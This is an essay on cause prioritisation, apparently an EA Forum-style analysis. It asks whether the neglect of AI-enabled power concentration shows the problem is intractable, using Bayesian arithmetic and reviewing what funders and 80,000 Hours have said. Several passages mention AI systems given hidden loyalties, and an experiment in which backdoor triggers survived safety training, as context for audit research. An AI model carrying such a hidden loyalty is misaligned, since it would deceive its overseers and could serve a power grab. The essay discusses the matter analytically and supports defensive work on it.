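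This helps the sceptic less than it seems to. GiveWell also thinks that people give a great deal of money with very little thought, and that they extremely rarely, and perhaps never, choose strategically between causes. If so, most of the people who don't work on a given problem never compared it with anything else, and the sceptic's first premise doesn't hold for them. GiveWell adds that one or two idiosyncratic funders can turn an underfunded cause into an overfunded one. When a cause's budget depends so heavily on one or two people's tastes, it is poor evidence of what competent people in general have concluded.

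*How efficient is the charitable market*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, guesses that charity is far less efficient than finance. A good reason to expect this is that a trader who finds an underpriced share makes money by buying it, which helps correct the price, whereas a donor who finds a neglected problem earns nothing, and the people who overlooked it lose nothing.

Brian Tomasik, commenting on GiveWell's essay, gave another reason: charity has no common unit of good. Someone with unusual values, such as concern for insects, should expect to find opportunities that nobody else wants. GiveWell agreed, but replied that having values very different from everyone else's is itself a reason for some doubt. Neither point has much bearing on AI power concentration, since people with ordinary values can also object to a permanent dictatorship.

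### How far neglect should lower the odds

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the strength of the inference:

- Odds that the problem is solvable, given neglect = prior odds × (chance of neglect if solvable ÷ chance of neglect if unsolvable)

A problem is "solvable" here if more work could appreciably reduce it. The prior odds that it is solvable should be estimated without considering how many people work on it, because otherwise that evidence will be counted twice.

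Suppose people have known about a problem for decades and, before considering how many people work on it, we give it a 50% chance of being solvable. Suppose also that such a problem has a 90% chance of being neglected if it is unsolvable and a 30% chance if it is solvable. Out of 100 unsolvable problems and 100 solvable ones, people would then neglect 90 and 30 respectively. Since 30 of these 120 neglected problems are solvable, learning that the problem is neglected lowers the probability that it is solvable from 50% to 25%.

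If someone described the problem only recently, most people who could work on it have not heard of it, so they would probably neglect it even if it were solvable. Suppose the chance of neglect is 90% for an unsolvable problem and 85% for a solvable one. Then, out of 100 problems of each kind, 175 are neglected and 85 of those are solvable, so neglect lowers the probability that the problem is solvable only from 50% to 49%.

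The table shows the value of an extra person on a neglected problem with 30 workers, relative to an extra person on an equally important problem that has 1,000 workers and is certainly solvable. It assumes that if the neglected problem is solvable, an extra person would achieve as much on it as on the other problem when both have the same number of workers.

| Returns curve | η | Ignoring the evidence from neglect (50%) | Recently described (49%) | Long in view (25%) |
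|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 | 17 | 16 | 8.3 |
| Square root | 0.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Slower than square root | 0.375 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.93 |

Even for the old problem, the evidence from neglect does not cancel the advantage of joining a small field if returns are logarithmic or square-root. It narrowly cancels that advantage if η is 0.375. The case for the neglected problem is weaker when the fields are closer in size. With 60 people against 300, a 25% chance that the neglected problem is solvable favours working on it only if returns are logarithmic.

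The assumption about unsolvable problems makes little difference. If people neglected every one of them, the two probabilities would be 23% and 46% instead of 25% and 49%. The assumption about solvable problems is much more important, and it follows from the premises of the sceptic's argument:

- Chance of neglect if solvable = 1 − (chance that competent people looked × chance that they would have seen a lever × chance that they would then have worked on it)

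To get 30%, the three chances must average about 89%. To get 85% by changing only the first, the chance that competent people looked must fall to 19%. So the two examples can differ only in how likely it is that competent people looked at the problem.

Under logarithmic returns, the two jobs break even when the chance that the problem can be solved is 3%. By the formula, a sceptic who starts at even odds must believe that people would neglect a solvable problem of this kind only about 3% of the time to get that low. Under square-root returns, 19% of the time is enough.

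If neglect is evidence that a problem cannot be solved, then attention is evidence that it can. In the example of the old problem, people work on 70 of the 100 solvable problems and 10 of the 100 unsolvable ones, so a popular problem has an 88% chance of being solvable. The table assumes that misalignment, the larger field, is certain to be solvable, which favours it. If misalignment also started with a 50% chance of being solvable and the attention it receives raised that to 88%, the neglected problem would come out ahead by a factor of 1.06, even with an η of 0.375.

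A sceptic could strengthen the argument by pointing to many refusals. Suppose that ten funders have examined a problem, that each would have had a 20% chance of funding it if it were solvable, and that none would fund an unsolvable problem. If they decided independently, a solvable problem would go unfunded 11% of the time, and the probability that the problem is solvable would fall from 50% to 10%. If nine of them copied the first, a solvable problem would go unfunded 80% of the time, and the probability would fall to 44%. Funders talk to one another and read the same reports, so ten refusals are rarely as strong evidence as ten independent judgements would be.

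Dividing problems into solvable and unsolvable is crude, since neglect may be evidence that a problem is hard but not that it is hopeless. Adding a middle category changes the result little. Suppose that work on a problem is equally likely to yield normal returns, a tenth of normal returns or nothing, and that the chance of neglect in these cases is 30%, 60% and 90% respectively. Neglect then lowers the expected value of the work by 45%, compared with 50% when there are only two categories.

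### Failed attempts and absent attempts

A field can be small because people tried and gave up, or because nobody tried. The first is much stronger evidence that the problem is hard. In Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty, from the Global Priorities Project, only resources spent without success raise the estimated difficulty. If nobody has spent anything on a problem, the estimate stays the same, no matter how long ago someone first stated the problem.

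The model lets us express neglect as an equivalent amount of failed work. Suppose again that a problem has even odds of being solvable, and that any solution would take between 10 and 100,000 person-years. About 17 person-years of failure would lower the chance of solvability to 49%, and about 4,600 would lower it to 25%. Lowering it to 3% would take about 75,000, which is most of the way to the upper limit.

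So someone who infers from an old problem's neglect that it has only a 25% chance of being solvable is treating the absence of work as thousands of years of unsuccessful work. That can be reasonable, because the model ignores what people learn from a brief look. An expert may see within a week that every obvious approach fails, but that mostly rules out easy solutions. If a hundred experts each spend a week on the problem, that is about two person-years in total, less than the assumed minimum of 10 for a solution, so we would expect them to fail even if the problem is solvable.

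In the comments on his post, Cotton-Barratt advised against putting much effort into modelling how failure should change the estimated chance that a problem can be solved at all. He would make the best estimate from current information and use it for today's decisions. This is sensible for a single decision if the estimate reflects what people have actually tried.

### What happened when money arrived

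The best-documented failure comes from nuclear security. The MacArthur Foundation, a large American philanthropy, had funded the field for about forty years, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. In 2015 it began to concentrate its giving on a few "big bets", including nuclear risk, each with a time limit and a midpoint review. It spent just over $100 million on nuclear risk between 2015 and 2020, then decided to stop after a final $30 million programme, according to the foundation's *A year of critical work and tough calls*.

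The decision followed a 2020 external evaluation by ORS Impact, summarised in the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*. ORS found that the grantees had done a lot to reduce nuclear risk by developing credible policy proposals, contributing to small reductions in the production and storage of nuclear material, and helping to keep important diplomatic channels open. But ORS could not see a path from this work to the programme's ultimate goal. According to the foundation, the evaluation was meant to assess progress towards a stable nuclear regime and a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by the programme's deadline.

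Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that MacArthur's exit would leave a funding gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, even with new funders such as Longview. Toma described the field as still highly neglected. Some of that neglect does reflect a judgement about tractability, since MacArthur left after funding work in the field and paying for an evaluation of it. The sceptic's first premise is therefore true in this case.

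Even so, ORS assessed only whether one strategy would reach an ambitious goal by a fixed date, which is a narrower question than whether nuclear risk is tractable. The political climate also turned against that strategy about halfway through, when the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. The small reductions that ORS credited to the grantees are still benefits, and they suggest that more work on nuclear risk could achieve something. The evaluation should lower one's estimate of how quickly philanthropy can produce a major agreement, but it should barely change one's estimate of the probability that extra work helps at all.

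Funding for biodefence, by contrast, rose sharply. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation began a biosecurity programme in 2000, when the US government was spending about $50 million a year strictly on biodefence. By the 2010 fiscal year the budget was $1.09 billion, about 22 times as much, and Sloan closed its programme. GiveWell, which quotes these figures, is not convinced that Sloan caused the increase, and the anthrax attacks of 2001 are an obvious alternative explanation. Either way, the small budget in 2000 cannot have reflected a settled view in government that nothing could be done, though the later increase doesn't show that the danger fell.

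Asteroid impacts are the closest example of a neglected problem that proved solvable. People had told GiveWell that such risks were very likely to be neglected, because they sound far-fetched and work on them would probably never produce a visible benefit. But GiveWell found that tens of millions of dollars were going into detection and that expected deaths from impacts had reached a fairly low level by 2013. Detection reduces expected deaths mainly by showing that known asteroids will not hit the Earth, so part of the solution was discovering that the danger was smaller than it might have been. Restraining governments is a much harder kind of problem, because governments can resist.

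None of these cases is a clean test of whether neglect is evidence that a problem cannot be solved. Foundations publish evaluations of programmes they ran, so problems nobody tried to solve leave no such record. The cases do show that we can learn little from a funding total alone. Nuclear security was short of money after 2023 because its largest funder had left. Biodefence was short of money in 2000 but had over a billion dollars a year within a decade.

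### Other reasons for neglect

A problem may be neglected because it is new, which doesn't make it less tractable. If anything, it is more tractable, because nobody has yet taken the best opportunities. But this kind of neglect may not last. GiveWell found other funders entering its supposedly ignored area at about the same time it did, so the area was already becoming less neglected. If others are about to do the same work, someone who does it first only gets it done sooner.

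People also neglect problems whose victims have no influence, such as farm animals or future generations. Political change is harder when the victims cannot vote, donate or lobby, but this doesn't affect how hard the relevant research is.

A related cause of neglect is that nobody can charge a whole population for a slightly lower chance of dictatorship, the way a company can charge patients for a drug. This keeps profit-seekers out even when the work is easy, so it should encourage a donor who doesn't need to be repaid. It makes a problem less tractable only where the solution needs permanent support from people who would each rather leave the cost to others.

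*Market efficiency of philanthropy*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that global catastrophes may receive too little money because of scope insensitivity, the tendency to care hardly more about a very large harm than about a much smaller one. This bias distorts how people choose problems but has no bearing on whether a problem can be solved. The overview also cites Paul Christiano's (2013) argument that philanthropists neglect work that will not reliably look like a good idea in retrospect. For example, a foundation that funds vaccines can count the children it vaccinated, but if it funds safeguards against a coup and no coup happens, critics may reasonably say that there would have been no coup anyway.

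A problem is somewhat less tractable when the effects of work on it are hard to measure. A safeguard works just as well if nobody can measure its effect, but people take longer to learn which safeguards work and may keep funding useless ones. This matters most for programmes that improve by trial and error, and less for technical work that people can test in advance, for example by planting a hidden loyalty in an AI system and checking whether auditors find it.

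The sceptic's inference from neglect to intractability is strongest when a problem has powerful opponents, because they both discourage people from working on it and make success less likely for those who do. But once an estimate of tractability accounts for that opposition, the small number of people in the field adds little evidence. Someone who has already lowered their estimate of a proposal's chance of success because a government would fight it should not lower the estimate again because few people are working on the proposal, if fear of that government is what keeps others away.

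### Applying this to AI power concentration

Concentrated power is a very old problem that many people work on, but the AI-enabled version is new and few people work on it. A sceptic can say that competent people have studied concentrated power for centuries, or that hardly anyone works on the AI-enabled version, but the argument from neglect works only if both claims are true of the same problem.

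AI power concentration is the newer problem, and it still lacks a settled description. *New 80k problem profile*, which introduces 80,000 Hours' profile of the risk, calls the profile an interim overview and expresses the hope that people will soon understand the risk much better. Open questions included whether the greatest danger comes from deliberate power grabs, from people gradually losing influence as AI takes over their roles, or from governments losing their incentive to look after citizens whose labour they no longer need. If specialists are still working out what the problem is, outsiders have probably not examined it thoroughly enough to know that it has no solution.

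There is also no long record of failure. 80,000 Hours says so few people have tried anything that nobody yet knows what works. The $4 million grant programme it knew of in 2025 is about 4% of what MacArthur spent on nuclear risk in six years. Even if thirty people had worked full time for three years and achieved nothing, the model above would only lower the chance that the problem is solvable from 50% to 43%.

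Some of the other causes of neglect apply here. Nobody can capture the benefits of preventing a power grab, and success is very hard to measure. The victims' lack of influence explains less, because they would include almost everyone, including many people who are powerful today. The inaction of these powerful people is slight evidence that the problem can't be solved, since people with money and influence usually protect themselves from dangers they can see and reduce. But each of them may be waiting for others to pay, and many may not see the danger.

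Caution also keeps the field small. 80,000 Hours advises most people to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly for now, partly because badly executed plans could backfire. People who follow that advice stay out of the field without having concluded that the problem is unsolvable. Still, the danger of backfiring reduces the expected value of the work, especially for people with poor judgement about it.

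Neglect seems 80% to 90% likely even if AI power concentration is solvable. If neglect is 90% likely when the problem is unsolvable, then observing it moves a 50% chance that the problem is solvable to between 47% and 50%. A sceptic who thinks that more people have looked at the problem, and who puts the chance of neglect at 60% if it is solvable, gets 40%. With 30 people working on power concentration and 1,000 on the alternative, a research post on power concentration is the better choice at all of these probabilities and on all three returns curves in the table.

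Neglect is too weak as evidence to raise a pessimistic estimate by much either. Someone who starts with a 2% chance that the problem is solvable, because of the economic forces involved, will still be close to 2% after learning that the field is new and small. Whether 2% or 50% is the better starting estimate depends on what people could actually do about the problem, which can't be inferred from how many people work on it.

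Neglect will become better evidence as the problem gets older. If most large funders and AI policy researchers have examined AI power concentration by 2035 and only 30 people still work on it, the figures for the long-standing problem will be more accurate, and a drop to 25% would be reasonable.

A sceptic who wants to turn down a lobbying job on power concentration should point to the opponents rather than to neglect. On the earlier figures for 10,000 opponents, such a campaign would need an 83% chance of being winnable to compete with an equivalent campaign on misalignment. A 50% chance would be too low, even without counting the field's small size as evidence that the problem is intractable.

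## Was AI power concentration judged intractable on evidence or by default?

A sceptic could save a lot of argument by naming someone who had studied AI power concentration and found it intractable. The published record begins in 2008, long before the problem had its present name, and until 2025 most of it concerned either totalitarianism or AI risk in general. The value of each statement to the sceptic depends on its grounds, which are of five kinds:

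- Failed attempts: people tried to reduce the problem and did not succeed.
- Argument from structure: the forces involved gave someone a reason to expect that attempts would fail.
- Unexplained low score: someone rated the problem as hard to solve without saying why.
- No assessment: someone discussed the problem but not its tractability.
- Another reason: someone gave the problem low priority on other grounds, such as thinking it unlikely.

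Failed attempts are the best evidence of intractability, followed by structural arguments. An unexplained score is only as reliable as the judgement of the person who gave it. Someone who never assessed tractability, or who set the problem aside for another reason, gives the sceptic no support.

### Caplan on lasting totalitarianism

In his chapter on totalitarianism in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. Among political developments, he most wanted to avoid world government, because totalitarian regimes struggle to keep their members committed while freer and richer countries exist for comparison. He also worried about technologies that would solve the problem of succession, such as life extension for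 dictators or brain scans that kept doubters out of the ruling party.

Caplan mentions AI only in a footnote, where he responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a country which made a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could use it to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan thought modern communications made it "highly implausible" that the first country could keep its monopoly for long enough. He set the AI route aside because he considered it unlikely, not because he thought nobody could prevent it.

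He was mildly hopeful about preventing totalitarianism in general. He thought it extremely difficult to stop the development of any technology that people want to buy, but this is a structural argument against one approach, and he recommended others. He argued that individuals should be free to use new technologies while governments' use of them gets heavy scrutiny, and that countries should avoid merging into larger political unions. He also suggested that historians could explain how political centralisation is connected with totalitarianism, as historians of the Holocaust have done for racial hatred and genocide. He admitted that people might ignore such lectures, but thought them "worth a try".

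His probabilities also suggest that he thought political choices mattered a lot. His 5% estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall over the thousand years, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, he gives 3% if parents control it and 10% if governments regulate it extensively. These figures are not estimates of tractability, because they don't show how far a campaigner could affect the number of countries, but they would be odd if he thought the danger was beyond anyone's influence.

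Caplan, writing on the economics site Econlib (2008), worked out a marginal value for this kind of research. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-million lifetime risk to seven billion people has an expected cost of $70 billion. A book chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of eliminating that risk is then worth $70,000, which he thought was not bad for a couple of months' work. He also told readers not to lose sleep over his chapter, but by his arithmetic a tiny chance of success is no reason to set a large problem aside.

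### AI risk as a single cause

Open Philanthropy became the largest influence on how effective altruists spend money on AI, so its reasons matter more than most. An early investigation, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, mentioned that AI could become a "tool for social control", alongside the possibility that a powerful AI system's values would be misaligned with humanity's interests. It listed technical research and research in law, ethics, economics and policy among the things a philanthropist could fund. The danger of people using AI to control other people was therefore recognized from the start.

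In 2016 Open Philanthropy announced that AI risk would be a major priority. The announcement, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, credits the cause with "extremely high importance, high neglectedness, and reasonable tractability". Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the longer argument on the funder's current website, says that much more work could productively be done than was under way.

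That is a favourable rating, but it covers AI risk as a whole, so it doesn't show how tractable the funder thought power concentration was. The rating could rest almost entirely on hopes for technical research on misalignment, in which case the funder might have called the cause reasonably tractable while thinking power concentration hopeless. It might equally have thought that power concentration was tractable.

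Open Philanthropy distinguished between kinds of danger. Its focus-area page, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists misuse, accidents and harmful effects on society. The funder was interested in technical research to reduce accidents and in strategic and policy work to prepare society for major advances. In his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey (2017), the programme officer in charge, separated misalignment from "strategic risks", which concern how influential actors will react to the rise of advanced AI. Power concentration fits most naturally under strategic risks, so it had a place in the funder's scheme, but in a category that also covers many other ways for governments and companies to behave badly.

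### 80,000 Hours on stable totalitarianism

In an early version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Benjamin Hilton (2022) quoted two earlier authors on how AI could bring about a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or for ever. Allan Dafoe, in his 2018 research agenda for AI governance, had named "robust totalitarianism" as one of four sources of catastrophic risk from AI, and said that lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could enable it. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord had described an "enforced dystopia" that automated monitoring might make far more stable than the regimes of Hitler and Stalin. Ord added that technology also helps rebels, for example through encrypted messages, but he saw a credible chance that the balance would shift towards control. In the quoted passages, Dafoe and Ord discuss how such a regime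 might arise and how likely it is, but not how tractable the problem is.

Hilton did not make one either. He thought Caplan's 5% much too high, because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be truly perpetual. He knew of nobody working full-time on the risk and said he would be excited to see people work on the AI-enabled kind, but he was not sure what that work would look like. The profile categorized the problem as "sometimes recommended", with the remark that 80,000 Hours knew of fewer high-impact opportunities there than on its top problems. That remark comes closest in the record to a low score without grounds, but it is mild, since 80,000 Hours could have known of few opportunities because nobody had looked for them.

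The longer version of *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that 80,000 Hours published in 2024 does discuss tractability. It says that it "seems hard to make progress on this problem" because totalitarian states have typically fallen through war, resistance or failed successions, which individuals can hardly influence. The copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Stable totalitarianism*, puts this passage under the heading "Solvability". The profile also says that "maybe nobody's working on this problem for a reason."

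This argument is structural, and it has two weaknesses when applied to AI power concentration. First, it is about how totalitarian regimes end, whereas most work on AI power concentration is meant to prevent them from starting. The Khmer Rouge fell to a foreign army, but that is little evidence about whether an audit could uncover a hidden loyalty in a military AI system. Second, the argument is about what individuals can influence, and one person can have almost no influence on a problem that a thousand people would largely solve. 80,000 Hours instead defines solvability by what doubling the effort would achieve.

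The argument has force once a regime has established itself. If AI protects a dictator from foreign armies, rebels and old age, the three forces that ended past regimes, it will be too late for anyone to help. That is a reason to think all the useful work has to come early. 80,000 Hours apparently agreed, because it went on to recommend four kinds of mostly preventive work: AI governance, research into the risks of global coordination, defensive technologies and the protection of democratic institutions.

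In any case, doubts about solvability did not determine the ranking. 80,000 Hours wrote that the "only reason" the problem might not be among the most important in the world was that it seemed less likely than other catastrophes. It gave a rough calculation for the next century:

- Chance that technology makes permanent entrenchment possible: 25%
- Chance that a leader or group then tries it: 25%
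- Chance that the attempt succeeds: 5%
- Overall risk: 25% × 25% × 5% ≈ 0.3%

If the 0.3% estimate is right, it justifies the low priority without any argument about tractability. According to Thomas Kwa, many alignment researchers put the risk from AI at around 30%, which is a hundred times as high. When two outcomes are equally bad, a hundredfold difference in likelihood outweighs a thirtyfold difference in headcount, even with logarithmic returns. But the 0.3% depends on three guesses. Raising only the chance of success from 5% to 50% would lift the total to about 3%, and 80,000 Hours said that this number could be much higher or lower than its estimate.

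The low probability is also in some tension with the pessimism about progress. The risk seemed low to 80,000 Hours partly because it expected the rest of the world to make a big effort to stop anyone who tried, so it thought a large effort would probably work. One can consistently believe this and still think that one more person adds little because so many others will resist anyway, but that is a claim about crowding rather than tractability. 80,000 Hours raised the same point about money: one could count some large fraction of NATO's military spending, which was almost $1.2 trillion in 2023, as work against totalitarianism. It doubted that much of this spending was relevant, since hardly any of the institutions involved had considered the paths to the worst outcomes.

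### What the statements up to 2024 amount to

| Year | Source | What it contributes | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Caplan, in Bostrom and Cirkovic | A lasting monopoly on AI is implausible; some measures against totalitarianism are worth trying | Another reason |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* | AI risk as a whole has "reasonable tractability" | No separate assessment found |
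| 2017 | Dewey | Strategic risks differ from misalignment | No separate assessment found |
| 2018 | Dafoe, quoted by 80,000 Hours | AI could make totalitarianism robust | No assessment found |
| 2020 | Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours | AI could make an enforced dystopia last | No assessment found |
| 2022 | Hilton | It is unclear what work on the AI-enabled kind would look like | No assessment |
| 2024 | 80,000 Hours, on solvability | Individuals can hardly influence what ends totalitarian states | Argument from structure |
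| 2024 | 80,000 Hours, on priority | The risk is below 1% | Another reason |

The table lists no failed attempts. The one structural argument is about a narrower problem than AI power concentration, and 80,000 Hours gave a different reason for the ranking. These sources therefore don't support the claim that experts looked into AI power concentration and found it intractable.

It also goes too far to say that effective altruists simply assumed the problem was intractable. Caplan and 80,000 Hours mostly thought the danger unlikely, and Open Philanthropy treated it as part of a larger cause that it rated as reasonably tractable. The priority was low by default in that nobody had worked out what an extra person could do about this particular problem, but the people who set the priority had other reasons, some of them good. Grantmakers may also have turned down projects on concentrated power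 after long private discussions. If so, those refusals would be better evidence than anything they published, but outsiders can't weigh them.

### The profile of 2025

80,000 Hours first published a profile of AI-enabled power concentration in April 2025, according to its topic archive. The short profile *AI-enabled power grabs* appears to be that first version. It draws largely on *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, and covers deliberate seizures of power by AI developers, military leaders, and politicians who entrench themselves in office. It lists several safeguards and calls for much more work to find the best ones. It does not rate the problem's solvability.

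Hadshar rewrote the profile later that year. The archive dates the update to October, but the audio version from 80,000 Hours gives December. The new version covers economic dominance and interference with what people can know, as well as the deliberate power grabs covered in the first. It also has a section on solvability and places the problem in the highest category.

The rankings "sometimes recommended" and "highest priority" apply to different problems, so the move from one to the other is not a reversal. Stable totalitarianism requires a regime that dominates much of the world and lasts for millennia, while AI power concentration could do enormous harm even if it lasted only decades. A person could accept the 0.3% estimate for stable totalitarianism and still be very worried about AI power concentration.

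Widening the subject to include economic dominance also affects tractability. An audit for hidden loyalties may help prevent a coup, but it does nothing about a company that grows rich lawfully until governments depend on it. The wider definition therefore makes the problem larger without making the audit more useful. Lizka Vaintrob warned about this kind of redefinition.

### Reasons for and against solvability

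80,000 Hours currently calls the problem "so neglected that it's hard to tell yet how tractable it is" and gives two reasons for optimism.

One reason for optimism is that nearly everyone would lose from extreme power concentration, including most people who are powerful today, because a rival might end up in charge. This shared interest makes cooperation easier, but it doesn't guarantee that people will act together in time, as the history of coups shows. 80,000 Hours discusses that history in a note to the same profile. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Plotters can succeed against far more opponents by keeping them from coordinating, through intimidation, confusion or the impression that the new rulers already have support.

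The other reason is that some concrete measures already look promising, even though people have only begun to think about the problem. 80,000 Hours says that alignment audits and better security inside AI companies "seem quite tractable". But a tractable measure can still solve very little of the problem, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that nobody knows how much of it would remain if people carried out every measure on its list.

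Against these it sets several reasons for pessimism:

- The economic forces may be too strong. AI could replace most human workers, and a company whose AI systems improve themselves could pull far ahead of its rivals. In the extreme case, whatever happened next would be for that company to decide.
- People may not see what is happening, because progress is too fast or because those gaining power hide it.
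- Those who stand to gain are often powerful already. They may oppose safeguards, and people in authority may simply remove them when they become inconvenient.

All three are structural arguments, and the third is the most worrying for anyone who hopes to build something lasting. The first depends heavily on how AI develops. If several companies keep pace with one another, no single company can decide what happens next, but 80,000 Hours thinks nobody yet knows whether they will keep pace.

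It concludes that the problem is "not clearly impossible to solve" and deserves much more effort. A problem of unknown tractability can belong in the highest category because the average over the possibilities can be respectable even when most of them are bad. If a doubling of effort is equally likely to solve 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the problem, it will solve 3.7% on average. That is 2.7 times less than the 10% that Kwa uses as a baseline, well below the break-even ratio of 33. But nearly all of that average comes from the 10% case. If the possibilities are instead 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, the average is 0.37%, which is 27 times less than the baseline and close to break-even. "Hard to tell" therefore supports a high ranking only if a fairly good outcome is a realistic possibility, which the sceptic disputes.

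It also matters a little that Hadshar helped write the paper the first version relied on, since people who work on a problem tend to think it worth working on. To her credit, she wrote in *New 80k problem profile* that readers should not take the profile as an authoritative or consensus view.

Some objections to prioritising the problem apply however tractable it is. One is that concentrated power might reduce other dangers, since a single AI developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety, and a single dominant country would have no rival to fight a great war with. 80,000 Hours answers that there are other ways to manage those risks and that the race for dominance could make them worse, but it isn't sure whether the overall effect on other AI risks is good or bad. A commenter on Hadshar's post was unworried, arguing that people benefit less and less from extra wealth for themselves,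 so even selfish rulers who controlled stars and galaxies would have plenty to spare for others.

### Advice for typical and well-placed workers

80,000 Hours ranks the problem high but tells most people not to work on it directly for now. It says they should keep the risk in mind, especially if they work at an AI company or in AI governance, where a new policy or technology can affect who holds power. For people who are "well placed", it says working on the problem is pretty likely to be their best option.

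This looks inconsistent if one treats workers as interchangeable, as in a headcount. With logarithmic returns, and with 30 people working on power concentration and 1,000 on misalignment, a typical person who would be average at misalignment work would do better there only if they were less than 3% as effective on power concentration as the average specialist. With square-root returns, the threshold is 17%.

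Such a low figure is more plausible than it sounds. 80,000 Hours says there "certainly aren't many jobs" in the field, and it has no interventions it feels confident directing lots of people towards. A motivated graduate without an employer may add almost nothing to the field's effort. The possibility of doing harm lowers the figure further. If a harmful project does as much damage as a helpful one does good, a worker's expected value falls to 3% when about 48% of their projects are harmful. If harmful projects do three times as much damage, the share needed is about 24%, and if they do ten times as much, it is about 9%. If the share rises slightly higher, the expected value turns negative, and the field's small size is no longer a reason to join it.

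The calculation based on headcount may be roughly right for a well-placed person, who has a job to go to or can create one, and has the judgement to avoid the worst mistakes. So the advice implies that differences between people matter more here than differences between fields, which fits the weight that 80,000 Hours gives to personal fit. It does not imply that the problem is intractable, and a sceptic who quotes only its first half has misunderstood it.

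Keeping the risk in mind also helps. If 1,000 people working on AI safety and governance each gave it 1% of their time, that would equal ten full-time workers, a third of the size of the field. These people already have colleagues and some influence over decisions. This is probably the easiest way to increase the effort, though 1% of somebody's time is unlikely to produce new research.

### Signs of a changed judgement

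A comment on *New 80k problem profile* is the clearest sign that funders are reconsidering. In it, a Coefficient Giving staff member wrote that the risk seemed "equal or greater" compared with AI takeover, and was no longer sure that effective altruists and AI safety researchers had been right to focus more on misalignment. The commenter hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on power concentration by 2027, and said people with plans could apply to the commenter's team for money to change careers.

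This is one person's opinion in a comment section, and most of it is about the size of the risk. On tractability, the commenter predicts that the work will be "rough going for the first 50 people", because much of it will be clarifying the problem and deciding what to do. If so, a field of a few dozen people is still doing that early work. The next twenty may have little to show for it, and most of their value will come from what they enable later workers to do. The hoped-for growth would also remove much of the advantage of joining a neglected field. If the field grew from 30 to 300 people while misalignment stayed at 1,000, the advantage of joining it over misalignment would fall from a factor of 33 to 3.3 with logarithmic returns, and from 5.8 to 1.8 with square-root returns.

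The change at 80,000 Hours has lasted into 2026. It now lists extreme power concentration among its core problems, directly after power-seeking AI systems. Its archive on AI-enabled power grabs contains eleven podcast episodes, all from October 2025 or later, including seven from between January and July 2026. In one, Hadshar argues that automating human labour will break the political system. Another is about a small team of activists who helped to pass AI safety laws in America. A podcast costs far less than a grant programme, so the episodes show interest but don't measure how much money or staff has moved. The interest did not follow any new finding about tractability. The profile had already called the problem one of the most pressing, even though it said nobody could say how solvable the problem was.

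### Doubts about politics, or a taste for technical work

AI power concentration may have been a low priority earlier because effective altruists had sensible doubts about politics. Freiman (2025) defends those doubts in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* against critics such as the philosopher Brian Leiter, who think that donors should support radical political reform instead of charities.

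Freiman imagines hundreds of children drowning in a huge lake while the community organises to build a fence around it. A volunteer can help with the fence or serve as a lifeguard. The fence will have either enough builders without the volunteer or too few even with them, whereas a lifeguard will save several children, so Freiman concludes that choosing the fence would be wrong. He thinks political action is usually like this, because one more vote or activist rarely decides anything. Leiter had complained that such calculations guarantee the preservation of the existing system. Freiman replies that a rule can be good for everyone to follow and still be a bad guide for one person who knows that others won't follow it.

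Freiman's reasoning is sound for the case he describes, but that case assumes the volunteer makes no difference. If the fence would save 500 children and a lifeguard would save three, the volunteer should choose the fence whenever the chance of making the difference is above 0.6%. Freiman accepts that institutional change is sometimes the best thing an individual can work on, and that effective altruism then recommends it. So his argument cannot show in advance that AI power concentration is a bad choice. The thirty-first specialist in a new field is also in a very different position from the millionth voter. A sceptic can still use Freiman's possibility of "too few even with them", because thirty-one people may be too few to counter a government, just as thirty were.

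The 2024 profile comes close to this reasoning when it says that individuals can hardly influence wars and revolutions. The reasoning doesn't appear in any of the other statements in the table. It is therefore a plausible explanation of why the problem had low priority, but mostly a reconstruction.

The less flattering explanation is that effective altruists prefer technical or measurable work, and passed over power concentration because it looked like neither. The preference for technical work fits the evidence better. When 80,000 Hours wanted examples of measures against power concentration that seem tractable, it chose audits and information security, and it describes the agenda of distributing power through policy as "less well-scoped" than the others. The preference for measurable work doesn't fit well with Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI risk a major priority in 2016, when research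 on aligning superintelligent AI was about systems that did not exist and nobody could count the catastrophes it prevented.

That taste may be justified. Researchers can test an audit in advance, while a campaign for a new law may teach its organisers very little even when it fails. But people who prefer technical problems should have been drawn to the technical part of power concentration, and for years hardly anyone was. They may not have known it existed. 80,000 Hours traces the idea that secret loyalties are feasible partly to an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, where researchers trained models with hidden triggers that survived the usual safety training. Before results like that, the problem would have looked almost entirely political.

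Neither explanation helps the sceptic much. A general doubt about politics applies equally to regulation aimed at misaligned AI, and Open Philanthropy was willing to support AI policy work early on. To explain why power concentration should get less, the sceptic needs a reason to think it is politically harder to address. The best candidate is that limits on power threaten the governments and companies that would have to adopt them.

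## What could be done about AI power concentration, and does any of it work?

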